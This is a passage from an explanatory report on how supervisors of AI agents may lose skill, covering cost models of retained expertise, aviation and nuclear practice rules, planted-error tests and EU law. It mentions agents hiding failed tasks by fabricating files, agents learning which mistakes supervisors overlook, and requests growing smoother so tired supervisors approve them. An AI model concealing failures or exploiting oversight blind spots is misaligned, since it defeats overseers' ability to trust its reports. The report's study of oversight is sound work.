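which is true when q is below about 0.24. With half the decisions made carefully, the candid wording would win by a wide margin, 85% to about 65%. With one in ten, the smooth wording would win, 92% to 81%. In this example, a minority of careful supervisors is enough to keep the training signal pointing in the right direction, but the protection disappears if that minority becomes too small.

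Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and don't show that it has happened. It requires a developer to train on approvals without checking them against anything else. A developer could break the loop by also recording whether the approved action later turned out to be harmful. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers are moving towards feedback from AI models instead of people, which they see as a further reason not to count on human feedback to correct the models. This shift also means fewer careless human approvals would end up in the training data.

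An agent might also learn which mistakes people tend to overlook. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents that couldn't complete a task hid the failure, for example by fabricating a file. An agent that could predict what its supervisor won't inspect could hide its failures there, and even a skilled supervisor would miss them.

### Three objections

One view is that the effects are modest and will shrink as people get used to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. That explains why supervising an agent is harder, but it doesn't show that supervisors lose skill. They also cite users' own reports and an experiment in which people writing essays with a language model showed weaker connectivity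 between brain regions, but weaker connectivity during an easier task is not evidence of a lasting loss of skill.

Their last reply is that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. This is more persuasive for knowledge about agents than for knowledge about the work, since the shop's renewal records stay the same when a new model comes out. The colonoscopy studies from Norway and the single centre also partly support the objection. But people can adapt in the wrong direction. A third of the developers Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they had become less careful with permissions over time.

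Mitchell and colleagues argue that better tools can solve only part of the problem. They propose several tools themselves, but they point out that using an explanation requires the same abilities that are declining, and that explanations can be wrong or can increase misplaced trust. Experiments with approval screens support this argument. People who used the Cumulative Consent Ledger still approved 24% of harmful requests, even though every statement on the screen was correct.

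Tools can still reduce how much the supervisor has to know. With the decision package, the manager doesn't need to remember how renewals work, because the request lists the 2,300 customers who paid last month. But somebody had to know about renewals to build that check, and somebody has to notice when the shop changes its subscription system and the check stops working. Good tools therefore move part of the skill from the supervisor to the people who maintain the tools. They may also give an organisation less reason to keep the supervisor in practice. Gan and Gan explore this with a model of how much skill an organisation chooses to keep.

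Mitchell and colleagues argue that people will need to stay skilled at catching agents' mistakes even as alignment improves. They say that agents that reliably do what people want depend on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that safety frameworks and laws require oversight now. The legal point is weak, since a rule can outlive its purpose. Their better argument is that different users want conflicting things from a flexible system, so some failures will remain however good the model is. For example, an agent that perfectly understood the instruction to delete old customers would still need someone to decide what to do about the subscribers.

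They also argue that training on people's preferences can't replace oversight if the people giving feedback have stopped paying attention, because users tend to prefer fluent, confident answers. As with the training loop, this argument applies only where developers use such feedback without an independent check. The replies justify keeping skilled supervisors for now, but they don't establish that every task will need a supervisor in ten years.

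### The missing study

Mitchell and colleagues cite no study that followed people who approve agents' actions for months and measured whether their unaided skill changed. Gan and Gan's September 2026 review, which draws mainly on medicine and aviation, doesn't include one either. Such a study may exist, but for now the claim that approving agents' actions erodes skill is a reasonable inference from other kinds of work.

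The evidence on AI agents concerns supervisors' attention and habits rather than their skill. Anthropic compared testers at different points in a session, which can't show change over months. Its users' approval rate rose, but that doesn't show whether their skill changed. Developers who say they have become less careful may still be able to spot every error when they look.

Gan and Gan propose linking records of what people do at work to repeated tests of how well they detect errors. The colonoscopy studies suggest that such a study should also include similar people who don't use agents, so that a change in workload or ordinary learning isn't mistaken for an effect of AI. It should use seeded errors too, so that the researchers know exactly how many errors there were to find.

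## How much unaided skill must an organisation keep?

If approving agents' actions erodes skill, an organisation can accept some of the loss as long as it keeps enough people who can spot errors when the usual help is missing. Gan and Gan built a mathematical model of how much skill an organisation would choose to keep, which may be much less than it needs.

### A checker that sometimes fails

Their example is a company that maintains an important software service. Staff review each change with the help of an automated checker, which usually works but is sometimes unavailable. People who don't practise finding errors gradually get worse at it. The company can slow this decline by paying for training or by having staff do some routine checking by hand, which takes longer than leaving it to software.

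Suppose the company buys a better checker that finds nearly every error while it works. Skilled staff then add little unless the checker fails, but the company has to pay for their practice all the time. A company minimising the total cost of errors, practice and training will therefore cut back on practice. The managers in the model foresee the resulting loss of skill and accept it.

Gan and Gan simulated three companies that differ only in how good their checker is. Each company bears the full cost of the errors it misses. The table shows the companies after a long spell without failures, and then after the checker stops working. A "period" has no fixed length.

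| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Skill held | Errors caught while the checker works | Caught when it first fails | Caught after 5 periods | Caught after 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The company with the strongest checker catches almost every error until the checker fails, and then catches about 20%. People with no special training would catch 12.6%, so very little of the staff's expertise is left. The company starts rebuilding that expertise at once, and after ten periods it is only about 6 percentage points behind the company with the weakest checker, so most of the danger comes at the start of the failure.

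### Adding up the evidence

The model uses d′, the measure of how well a reviewer tells harmful from harmless cases. When sources of evidence are independent of each other, their squared d′ values add up:

d′² = baseline evidence + human skill + checker's contribution

The baseline is what people without special training could notice. When two people check independently, the squares of their d′ values add. A person with a d′ of 1.5 and an independent checker with a d′ of 2 therefore have a combined d′ of 2.5, because 2.25 + 4 = 6.25. The "skill held" column in the table uses d′ squared.

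The company with the intermediate checker has a baseline of 0.25, skill of 2.46 and a checker that contributes 6.25. These add up to 8.96, so d′ is about 2.99. All three companies wrongly flag 5% of harmless changes, and z(5%) is about −1.645. Rearranging the definition of d′ gives

z(catch rate) = d′ + z(false refusal rate) ≈ 2.99 − 1.645 ≈ 1.35,

which corresponds to a catch rate of 91.1%. When the checker fails, its 6.25 disappears. The remaining 2.71 gives a d′ of about 1.645, so z(catch rate) is 0 and the company catches 50% of errors.

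To catch 90% without the checker, the company would need a d′ of 1.282 + 1.645 ≈ 2.93. Squaring this gives 8.56, and subtracting the baseline leaves a required skill of 8.31, but the company has only 2.46. The gap looks larger because skill is in squared units, but d′ would still have to rise from about 1.6 to 2.9.

Under the same formula, a better checker makes staff skill less valuable. Raising skill from 1 to 2 would increase the catch rate from 30% to 44% with no checker, from 59% to 68% with the weakest checker, and from 99.4% to 99.6% with the strongest. On an ordinary day, a company with the strongest checker would therefore gain almost nothing from its training budget.

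### Training takes time

In the simulation, new training starts to help in the next period. Real training may take longer, so Gan and Gan also work through an example with a delay. In their example, a company needs a skill level of 1, loses 10% of its skill each period, and gets no benefit from new training until four periods after the checker fails. It therefore has to rely on its existing skill when the checker fails and for the next three periods.

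If the company starts with exactly 1, its skill falls to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729. To have 1 left in the last of those periods, it has to start with

1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.372.

If a share q of skill survives each period and new training takes L periods to have an effect, the company needs a starting skill of at least the required level divided by q^(L−1). With the same loss and delay, guaranteeing the 90% catch rate from the intermediate example would require a starting skill of about 8.31 × 1.372 ≈ 11.4, more than four times what that company has.

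Training can reduce this requirement only if it is already under way when the checker fails. In the simpler example, if new trainees add 0.1 in each period, they exactly replace the 10% loss, and the company can start with 1. The requirement also falls if staff regain skill by checking manually during the failure, or if the failure ends sooner.

### The lowest cost or a guaranteed minimum

Over a long simulated history in which the checker is down about a fifth of the time, the company with the strongest checker misses 8.8% of errors and the company with the weakest misses 15.0%. During failures the order reverses, with 41.3% missed by the first company and 23.0% by the second. Those rates imply the following split for every 1,000 errors:

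| Checker | Missed while it works | Missed during failures | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 104 | 46 | 150 |
| Strongest | 5 | 83 | 88 |

The strongest checker is clearly better if every error does the same damage. If an error during a checker failure did more than about 2.7 times as much damage as one at any other time, the company with the strongest checker would suffer more harm, unless it had expected this and kept more skill. Errors may also be more common during failures, since a software change could disable the checker and introduce errors at the same time. An attacker who could choose the moment would strike when the checker first fails after working for a long time, because 78.5% of errors then get through.

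A company can protect itself by keeping enough skill to catch a minimum share of errors, such as half, even during a failure. Gan and Gan find that this guarantee adds no cost for the companies with the two weaker checkers, because they already keep enough skill. For the company with the strongest checker, it raises the cost per period from 0.701 to 0.807 in the model's units, or about 15%. The company with the weakest checker has a cost of 1.835, so using the strongest checker and keeping a reserve of skill still costs much less than avoiding good checkers.

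A guaranteed minimum also doesn't require anyone to estimate how often failures happen, which is hard when they are rare. Someone still has to decide how high the minimum should be, and a strict one requires much more skill. Catching 99% of errors during a failure would take a skill level of 15.5, more than six times that of the company with the intermediate checker.

British financial regulators require a related kind of minimum. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) explains that firms must set an impact tolerance for each important service, meaning the most disruption the service can bear, and show that they could stay within it in severe but plausible conditions. However, a bank that kept approving loans on schedule could meet a limit on downtime even if its staff could no longer recognise a bad loan.

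Averaging several risks into one score can make a missing fallback look less serious. *When Not to Automate* (2026) proposes a protocol for deciding which jobs to automate and gives the example of a loan-approval job with no manual fallback. The job scores 0.61 for lost resilience, below the protocol's threshold of 0.70, so only a later check of the combined risks flags it. A minimum requirement that someone be able to do the job during a failure would expose the problem directly.

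### Who pays for missed errors

The companies in the table pay for all the damage they cause. If the company with the intermediate checker paid for only 30% of its damage, it would keep a skill level of 0.57 instead of 2.46, and would catch 23% of errors instead of 50% when the checker first failed. Full liability would remove that extra incentive to neglect skill, but the company would still catch only half of the errors at that point.

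Customers can't easily tell which companies have kept their skill, because AI can make everyone's finished work look good. Bauer (2026) argues in *The Institutional Window* that a company could show its skill by accepting more liability. This would cost less for a company whose staff can catch the AI's mistakes, because it would expect to pay less compensation.

Whether this works depends on contract law, because some courts refuse to enforce agreed damages far above the actual loss. Bauer runs a compliance advisory firm. The paper's calculations illustrate the argument but don't measure how companies behave. A liability promise only shows that a company has skill, and the company still has to pay for the practice that maintains that skill.

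### Alternatives to a reserve of skill

A company may not need much unaided skill if it can postpone decisions until the checker works again. Many of the actions that agents propose can wait. The online shop could wait a week to delete old customer records, but not to answer a customer whose order has to ship today.

A second checker could take over during a failure of the main one. To catch 90% of errors, the company with the intermediate checker would need a backup that contributes 8.56 − 2.71 = 5.85 to d′², nearly as much as the main checker. The backup would also have to keep working when the main checker fails, so two products that run on the same AI model would be a poor choice.

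The company can also accept more false refusals while the checker is down. Gan and Gan calculate that raising the false refusal rate from 5% to 20% would increase the share of errors caught when the checker first fails from 50.0% to 78.9% for the intermediate checker, and from 21.5% to 50.6% for the strongest. The skill needed to catch 90% of errors would fall from 8.31 to 4.26.

In return, staff would refuse an extra 150 of every 1,000 harmless changes, and somebody would have to review those again later. That may be acceptable for an afternoon, but over several months people would probably look for ways to avoid the check.

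### When an automated reviewer hands a case back

Claude Code's automated reviewer hands decisions back to a person after it has blocked an agent repeatedly. If Gan and Gan's model applies here, a better reviewer would lead organisations to keep less of the skill that people need for those decisions. This is an inference, because Gan and Gan don't discuss approval requests from agents.

A case that comes back may also be harder than the average error in the model, because the reviewer and the agent have already failed to find an acceptable way forward. The supervisor then has to catch up on a session they haven't been following, a difficulty missing from the model because it doesn't include situation awareness.

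In other ways, such a case is easier than a failure in the model. The agent waits for an answer, so the supervisor can take time to investigate. The reviewer is still working, and its reasons for blocking the agent are useful evidence, but the supervisor may defer to them or dismiss them as another false alarm.

The model may overestimate how much skill people lose when they stop answering routine requests, because it counts routine checking as practice. Clicking through harmless prompts probably teaches people little about recognising dangerous commands.

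An outage of the whole reviewer would be closer to the failure in the model. If the program went back to manual approval, people who were out of practice would get every request, including the routine ones that seem to wear down attention. It would be safer to let reversible actions continue and hold the irreversible ones until the reviewer is back. An organisation that plans to rely on its staff in an outage needs evidence that they can still catch errors without the reviewer.

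### The invented numbers

Gan and Gan chose the model's numbers for illustration and didn't estimate them from real organisations. They prove that, under certain conditions, a better checker never leads a cost-minimising company to invest more in skill. This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers, although the size of the effect does.

The simulation's time scale is especially doubtful. A company without practice or training loses 15% of its skill each period, and the average failure lasts about eight periods. If a period is a month, that is far longer than an ordinary software outage, and if it is a day, people forget implausibly fast.

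In an outage of a few hours, the company would have no time to rebuild skill, so only the catch rate at the start would matter. A failure lasting many months is more plausible if the work has changed so much that the checker no longer covers it. But then the staff would face unfamiliar cases too, and their old skill might help less than it does in the model.

The 21.5% is also a worst case, since it follows a long spell without failures. Across all the simulated failures, the company with the strongest checker catches an average of 28.2% of errors in the first period, because it sometimes still has skill left from the previous failure.

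### Failures that nobody notices

In the model, the company knows at once that its checker has failed. Shelby describes a different failure, silent degradation, in which an AI system keeps answering on time but its answers get worse. This can happen when a supplier changes the underlying model or when the system starts to receive different kinds of cases. In one of Shelby's examples, a lender expands to a new group of customers and its credit model judges them badly, but the availability monitors all show no fault.

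A silent failure would be much worse for the company with the strongest checker. The 71.5% in the table depends on the company starting to rebuild skill immediately. If nobody noticed the failure, the company would have no reason to train anyone, and it would still be catching about 21.5% of errors after ten periods. Automation bias could lower that rate further, since staff would still take the lack of warnings to mean that nothing was wrong.

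Shelby argues that such partial failures will be normal for AI, but gives no measurements of how common they are. Even if they are rare, a company that relies on a reserve of skill has to test the checker regularly, or it won't know when to use the reserve.

### When a better tool makes skill more useful

The model's main result requires human skill and the checker to be substitutes, meaning that better checking makes extra skill less useful. Gan and Gan show that, given the formula for d′², this is always true when the false refusal rate is above about 2.3%. It is also true at lower rates if the checker catches at least half of the errors with only the baseline evidence. Anthropic's automated reviewer would probably meet this second condition, since it caught most real overreach in the company's test while rarely blocking ordinary actions.

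But the formula may be wrong for some tools, because it assumes that the person and the checker contribute independent evidence. If they tend to miss the same errors, as Anthropic's testers and automated reviewer did, the person adds less than the formula predicts.

Other tools could make skill more valuable. A request that shows where a file's contents came from may mean little to a beginner but reveal a serious problem to someone who knows the business. The organisation would then have a reason to keep its experts even while the tool works. A decision package could have this effect, but it could also reduce the need for skill by stating the action's consequence.

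Other economic models make different assumptions about this. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) treats AI assistance and human effort as perfect substitutes, so more assistance means less effort and less skill. Because the decline in skill follows from that assumption, the model can't show whether real tools cause it. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) extends a model by Caosun and Aral that splits AI's benefit into a part that is the same for everyone and a part that depends on the worker's skill.

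Catrinescu's model also suggests that a company may struggle to rebuild its skill. In the model, juniors become experts only by practising on work that AI doesn't cover, and that work shrinks as AI improves. By 2035 the simulated firm has lost only 1.5% of its output, but its capacity for work that AI can't do has fallen by at least 41%. These projections depend on an assumed pattern of AI adoption, but they suggest that a firm could have healthy accounts and still find, when its checker fails, that it has few people left to train new reviewers.

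### More reliable AI and less practice

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, distinguish improvements in an AI's capability (it does better work when it functions) from improvements in its reliability (it fails less often). A firm decides how much of the work to route through a person. Routing work through someone who is worse at it than the AI lowers output today but can build that person's skill for the next time the AI fails.

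In their basic model, where workers can't change employers, the AI's future capability doesn't affect how much skill the firm tries to preserve. Human skill affects future output only when the AI fails, however well the AI works the rest of the time. Gan and Gan get a different result because in their model staff also find errors while the checker is working. A better checker does more of that work itself, even if it fails just as often.

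Reliability does matter to the firm in the basic model. As failures become rarer, the firm has less reason to involve people in the work. But people also need more involvement to stay skilled, because they get fewer chances to handle a failure. The share of work a person must take part in to keep their skill constant is

h = γ / (φπ + γ),

where π is the chance that the AI fails, γ is how fast people forget, and φ is how fast they learn. With the rates from one of the paper's illustrations (γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5), a person has to take part in 55% of the work if the AI fails half the time. This rises to 86% if it fails one time in ten, and to 98% if it fails one time in 100.

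Bauer applies the same formula to particular jobs and gets 75% for software development and 92% for radiology. These figures depend on uncertain estimates of how fast people learn and forget. The formula also covers only workers less skilled than the AI. Singh and colleagues assume that anyone at or above the AI's level keeps their skill without practice, which is hard to believe given the evidence from airline pilots.

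When workers can change employers, a firm can also benefit from skill that another firm paid to develop. In one example with two identical firms, one ends up involving its workers fully and building their skill, while the other doesn't and later draws on the same pool of workers. The second firm earns more per worker (7.73 compared with 7.47). An organisation that expects to hire experienced reviewers in an emergency is relying on other employers to train them, and those employers have the same incentive not to.

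Skilled people may still not pay attention. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that motivating people to oversee AI becomes harder and more expensive as the AI gets more reliable.

The 98% involvement requirement assumes that people learn only when the AI really fails. Gan and Gan allow training to replace routine work if tests show that it maintains the skill. In the formula from Singh and colleagues, if the real AI fails one time in 100, exercises that give people as much practice as an AI that fails one time in ten would reduce the required involvement from 98% to about 87%. More frequent or more effective exercises would lower it further.

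## How can supervisors' competence be maintained and tested?

An organisation that wants to keep a reserve of skill has to decide how much practice its supervisors need and how to test whether that practice works. The nuclear power and aviation industries faced both questions long before AI agents existed, because they also depend on people who can take over when automation fails.

### Minimum practice in control rooms and cockpits

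To keep an active licence, an operator at an American nuclear power plant must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the job every calendar quarter. That is 56 or 60 hours, about a ninth of full-time work. Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*, an operator who falls short must work 40 hours under another operator's direction before resuming the job. Those hours must include a complete tour of the plant and all required shift handovers. Operators of reactors that don't produce power need only four hours a quarter, and six supervised hours if they fall short.

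Working a shift doesn't prove that someone could handle an emergency, since most shifts don't include one. Operators therefore take an operating test every year and a written examination in each training cycle, which lasts up to two years. Where relevant to the plant's design, they also practise handling losses of coolant and electrical power every year, and a malfunction of an automatic control system every two years. They can do most of this on a simulator that closely reproduces the plant. If an emergency drill uses the real control panel, operators can talk through what they would do instead of touching the controls.

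eCFR's *Pilot qualification* requires an airline pilot to have made at least three take-offs and landings within the past 90 days, in the same type of aircraft or an approved simulator. A pilot who misses the minimum must make three more, supervised by a check pilot, including a take-off with a simulated failure of the most critical engine. The check pilot can demand extra manoeuvres before certifying the pilot as proficient.

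Both professions combine a minimum amount of practice, a test and a supervised return. Gan and Gan suggest the same combination for people who check AI's work, but would base the minimum on how many errors people need to catch, not on hours. Hours spent answering approval requests would be an especially poor measure for supervisors of AI agents, who can spend a whole quarter just clicking "approve".

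### Encouraging practice without measuring it

The pilots' rule doesn't require much flying by hand between take-off and landing. After an analysis of flight data found more errors in manual handling, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, in January 2013. It recommended that airlines let pilots fly by hand when their workload was low and include more manual flying in training, but airlines didn't have to comply.

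Three years later, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that the FAA hadn't determined whether pilots were flying by hand more often. FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but nobody had checked that figure across the industry. Of nine randomly selected airlines, only two analysed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged manual flying under normal conditions.

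Pilots' own accounts of flying by hand were not enough to show that they had kept their skills. The auditors cite a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Their average scores on a five-point scale ranged from 3.2 for take-offs to 2.4 for holding patterns, below the FAA's standard of 4. A pilot who evaluated others for the FAA told the auditors that most of them "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during a test, to reduce the chance of a mistake. A supervisor tested with the automated reviewer switched on could reduce the chance of a mistake in the same way.

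The auditors also asked how the FAA assessed monitoring, which is closer to what supervisors of agents do. FAA inspectors said they didn't know how to assess it beyond listening for pilots to say aloud that they had noticed a change. Only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans the auditors reviewed specifically mentioned monitoring. The auditors recommended measures that airlines could use to evaluate it, such as whether a pilot detects a change to the autopilot's settings. The FAA agreed to describe pilots' monitoring duties but refused to base training on such measures.

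FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) goes further than the agency's earlier safety alert. It recommends regularly evaluating how well pilots fly by hand, but advises airlines against quotas such as ten hours a month unless scientific evidence supports the number. This advice seems right for supervisors of agents too, as nobody has established how many hours of unaided work they need. An organisation still has to start with some number, but it should change it if test results show that it is too low or unnecessarily high.

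### Planting errors safely

Real harmful requests are too rare for regular tests, so Gan and Gan recommend planting errors among otherwise verified cases. A test measures only how well supervisors catch the kinds of error it includes, so it should include the kinds that the organisation needs them to catch. For example, a supervisor who spots every wrong email recipient may still approve deleting paying customers' records.

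Airport security tests screeners during ordinary work. Software inserts an image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, and afterwards notifies the screener that the threat was artificial. Managers can then measure how often screeners catch threats they might otherwise never see, although the rate may differ for real weapons if the artificial images are easier to recognise.

Planted approval requests are safer when they are created separately, with no tool call behind them. Anthropic planted its dangerous command by changing only the text that testers saw, which was harmless in a study environment. In a live system, a supervisor who approved the planted text would also approve the real command behind it without having read it. With a separate request, the program records the answer, immediately shows the supervisor a notice that it was a test, and then displays the next real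 request. If the testing software fails, planted requests should expire without doing anything.

Someone on duty also needs a list of the planted requests. Otherwise, a supervisor who reports one could cause colleagues to shut down a working system or warn customers about a deletion that was never going to happen.

Supervisors should know that tests take place, but not when. Some might suspect that a strange request is a test, but that does no harm as long as they refuse it. The danger is that they learn to recognise planted requests and pay less attention to the others. The FAA similarly warns airlines that familiar, repetitive exercises may not measure a pilot's underlying skill. The organisation therefore needs a supply of new cases, which it can base on its own near misses and its agents' mistakes. Some should look ordinary, like the email to the auditor.

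Becker and colleagues found in the laboratory that planted errors can also improve the performance they are meant to measure, so an organisation can't assume the catch rate will stay the same if the tests stop.

### How many cases a test needs

Tests have to include harmless requests as well as planted errors, because the share of errors caught doesn't show how well a supervisor tells the two apart. If two supervisors each catch 80% of planted errors, but one refuses 5% of harmless requests and the other refuses 50%, their scores on d′, a measure of this ability, are about 2.5 and 0.8. Someone independent should also check that the harmless requests really are harmless, because otherwise a supervisor could lose marks for finding a problem that the tester had overlooked.

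The standard error of d′ shows how much the score would typically vary by chance. It is approximately the square root of

H(1 − H) / (m × h²) + F(1 − F) / (n × f²).

Here H is the catch rate, F is the false refusal rate, and m and n are the numbers of harmful and harmless cases. The letters h and f are the heights of the bell curve at z(H) and z(F).

In Gan and Gan's model, for example, the company with the intermediate checker catches 50% of errors without the checker and wrongly flags 5% of harmless changes. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless cases, the harmful cases contribute about 0.016 and the harmless ones about 0.045. These add up to 0.061, and the square root of that total is about 0.25.

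Most of the uncertainty comes from the harmless cases, because only about five of the 100 will be refused, and one or two more or fewer makes a large difference. Adding 300 harmless cases reduces the standard error to 0.16, but adding 300 harmful ones reduces it only to 0.22. Harmless cases are also easier to find, so a tester who can run a longer test should usually add those.

With a standard error of 0.25, a measured d′ of 1.65 could plausibly mean a true value anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.1. The test can show that the company falls far short of the 2.93 it would need to catch 90% of errors, but it can't show a small decline. In the model, one period without practice or training would lower d′ by about 0.12, from 1.65 to 1.53, and that drop is far smaller than the chance variation between two such tests. To measure a change that small, the company would have to use more cases, wait longer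 between tests or combine the results of many people.

Regression to the mean can also make people seem to forget faster than they do. Gan and Gan correct for this by scoring two halves of each test separately and using one half to adjust the other. They also recommend recording how much practice and training people had between tests, so the organisation can estimate how much each contributes.

A test of 200 requests would take just under two hours at 33 seconds per request, the time people typically needed with the Cumulative Consent Ledger. Planting the same number of harmful requests (100) in ordinary work would take almost a year if a supervisor answers 20 requests a day and one in 50 is a test, because they would see only two tests a week.

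Concentrated tests can overstate how well supervisors perform in live work, because people know they are being tested and see far more harmful requests than usual. The radiologists in the study by Evans and colleagues did much better in the laboratory than in the clinic. An organisation therefore needs both concentrated tests, to measure each supervisor's skill, and planted requests in live work, to measure how many errors the whole team catches under normal conditions.

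### Telling missing skill from deference

A supervisor may do well in a test with the usual AI switched on because the AI finds most of the errors. Or they may do badly because they accept the AI's mistakes, even though they would have found the errors without it. Gan and Gan recommend testing the same people with and without the AI, and scoring the AI alone on the same cases.

The following example uses the human and checker scores from their intermediate company, with an invented result for the two working together.

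| Who judges the cases | d′ | d′² |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 1.65 | 2.7 |
| Checker alone | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| People with the checker, expected | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| People with the checker, measured | 2.6 | 6.8 |

The expected result assumes that people and the checker contribute independent evidence and that people use all of it. Here, people using the checker fall well short of that result and do barely better than the checker alone. Gaube and colleagues call it "synergy" when people and AI together do better than either alone, and consider it the most demanding form of effective oversight.

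The shortfall may arise because people and the checker use some of the same evidence, not necessarily because people defer to the checker. If the checker outputs only "pass" or "fail", part of any shortfall also arises because people get less information than its full score would give them.

A tester can check whether supervisors defer to the checker by using harmful cases that it wrongly passed. Say there are 80 of these, divided into two equally difficult sets of 40. Each supervisor judges one set alone and the other with the checker's verdict of "no problem found". Half of the supervisors see the verdict with the first set and half with the second, in case one set turns out to be easier.

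If supervisors catch an average of 24 errors alone but only ten when they see the checker's verdict, they have the skill but defer to the checker. Hiding the verdict until they have answered may help. If they catch ten either way, they lack either the skill or the necessary information. The tester can then give them a full decision package and repeat the test. Supervisors who still miss the errors probably need training.

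Scoring the checker on new cases can also reveal a failure that no one has noticed. These cases must come from current work, because a checker may still do well on last year's requests after the business has changed.

### Practice, breaks and rotation

Testing shows when skill is too low but does little to raise it. Mitchell and colleagues list measures employers could take, such as regular work without AI, enforced breaks, and rotation between tasks. They report no trial of these measures with people who supervise agents, so the evidence comes mostly from other kinds of work.

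Practice is the best-supported way to maintain competence. Besides the study of 126 airline pilots described earlier, Gan and Gan cite simulator tests by Ebbatson and colleagues (2010), which also linked manual handling to recent flying experience. They report that in medical education, simulation with deliberate practice has taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. An organisation might therefore be able to replace some routine work with exercises, which can include more errors in an hour than ordinary work does in a month. But exercises may not cover every kind of real case, so the tests should include unfamiliar ones.

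A predictable exercise may also prepare people poorly for a real failure. The American auditors cite a 2013 NASA study that tested pilots on abnormal events, both as scripted in typical airline training and in less predictable circumstances. The study found that practised responses might not carry over well to real flights. If a shop switches off its automated reviewer every first Monday of the month and plants the same wrong recipient each time, its supervisors will mainly learn to expect that error on that day.

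Breaks may help with tired attention, but not with lost skill. The catch rate was lower late in Anthropic's test sessions, which makes it plausible that breaks would help. The students in the secret app store recovered after a day or more without warnings, which supports a day away from approvals more than a ten-minute break.

Rotation can mean moving between different tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI. Only working without AI gives supervisors practice at the work they supervise. Moving a supervisor from customer records to invoices may relieve boredom, but they have to learn how invoices work and may miss errors that the previous supervisor would have caught. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that several people supervise a long task in shifts. Each change of shift then needs a proper handover, which reactor operators have to practise before they return to work.

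### Separating approval from its rewards

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who approves an action shouldn't benefit from its approval. They also want employers to remove productivity targets that discourage careful checking. Following Sterz and colleagues, they argue that supervisors must want to do the job well, be competent to do it, and work where doing it well is rewarded.

The case for a separate approver is based on incentives rather than on an experiment with agents. A separate approver also often knows less than the user. A colleague in another department could judge whether 2,300 paying customers should lose their accounts, but might not know what the manager meant by "old customers". For serious actions, the user could confirm the intention and someone else could check the consequences. Requiring both for every routine command would waste the second person's time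 and attention.

The same conflict affects testing, because an employer that needs more approvers has a reason to pass people who should fail. A nuclear plant can certify that its operators have passed, but the regulator can instead administer the written examination and the operating test itself. A company could similarly ask a different department or an outside specialist to write and mark its tests.

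### Watching the supervisors

Organisations can also look for warning signs in records of ordinary approvals. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether review time falls while the approval rate stays the same, or whether reviews take no longer when the agent's actions become more complex. Fewer refusals as a session goes on may be a sign of fatigue. They also propose a signal of their own, which is whether supervisors ask for more information when the stakes rise.

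None of these signals proves carelessness. An experienced supervisor may read faster, and a better agent may give people fewer reasons to refuse. When review time falls sharply, it makes sense to test supervisors with planted errors rather than discipline them.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge people's performance. They also warn of Goodhart's law, the tendency for a measure to stop being useful once it becomes a target. Supervisors with a minimum review time can leave the request open while they do something else, and those with a target for refusals can refuse harmless requests. Scoring d′ prevents these false refusals, because they lower the score, but it doesn't stop supervisors from warning each other about that week's planted request.

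Reporting only team results would be less intrusive but would hide which supervisor needs training. Reactor plants put safety first and keep each operator's test answers and results until the licence is due for renewal. For most office work, a reasonable compromise would be to give individual results to the supervisor and a trainer, give managers only the team's results and a list of who may currently approve alone, and keep the data out of pay decisions. Supervisors who fail could still lose permission to approve alone, so some incentive to cheat would remain.

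The agent should be tested too. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving it a task that can't be completed, such as summarising a deliberately deleted file, to see whether it admits the failure. Auditors can also compare the agent's account of its work with the raw logs. Mitchell and colleagues also propose checking whether requests become smoother and easier to skim as the supervisor tires, which could be an early sign of the training loop described above.

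### What European law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and intervene. They must also stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

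These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. Many agents won't be covered even then. For example, an agent that deletes a shop's old customer records is probably not a high-risk system, however much damage it could do.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes AI literacy, the subject of Article 4, as a requirement of the Act. The EU has been amending the Act, so organisations should check the current wording of Article 4 before relying on that description. AI literacy is also different from knowledge of the work. A manager could take an excellent course on how language models make mistakes and still not know that renewals don't update `last_order`.

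The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, can apply whether or not a system is high-risk. Its Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. According to the World Economic Forum's article, regulators have made clear that a token human review doesn't exempt a decision from this restriction. The reviewer needs the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh all the relevant data. A European company whose reviewers signed decisions as quickly as Cigna's doctors did would struggle to meet that standard.

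The AI Act has no equivalent of the reactor operators' quarterly shifts. Gan and Gan point out that it doesn't specify how overseers should stay competent while AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they would be competent when part of the system is unavailable. An employer could thoroughly train and appoint an overseer in 2028, but the Act sets no deadline for them to practise again.

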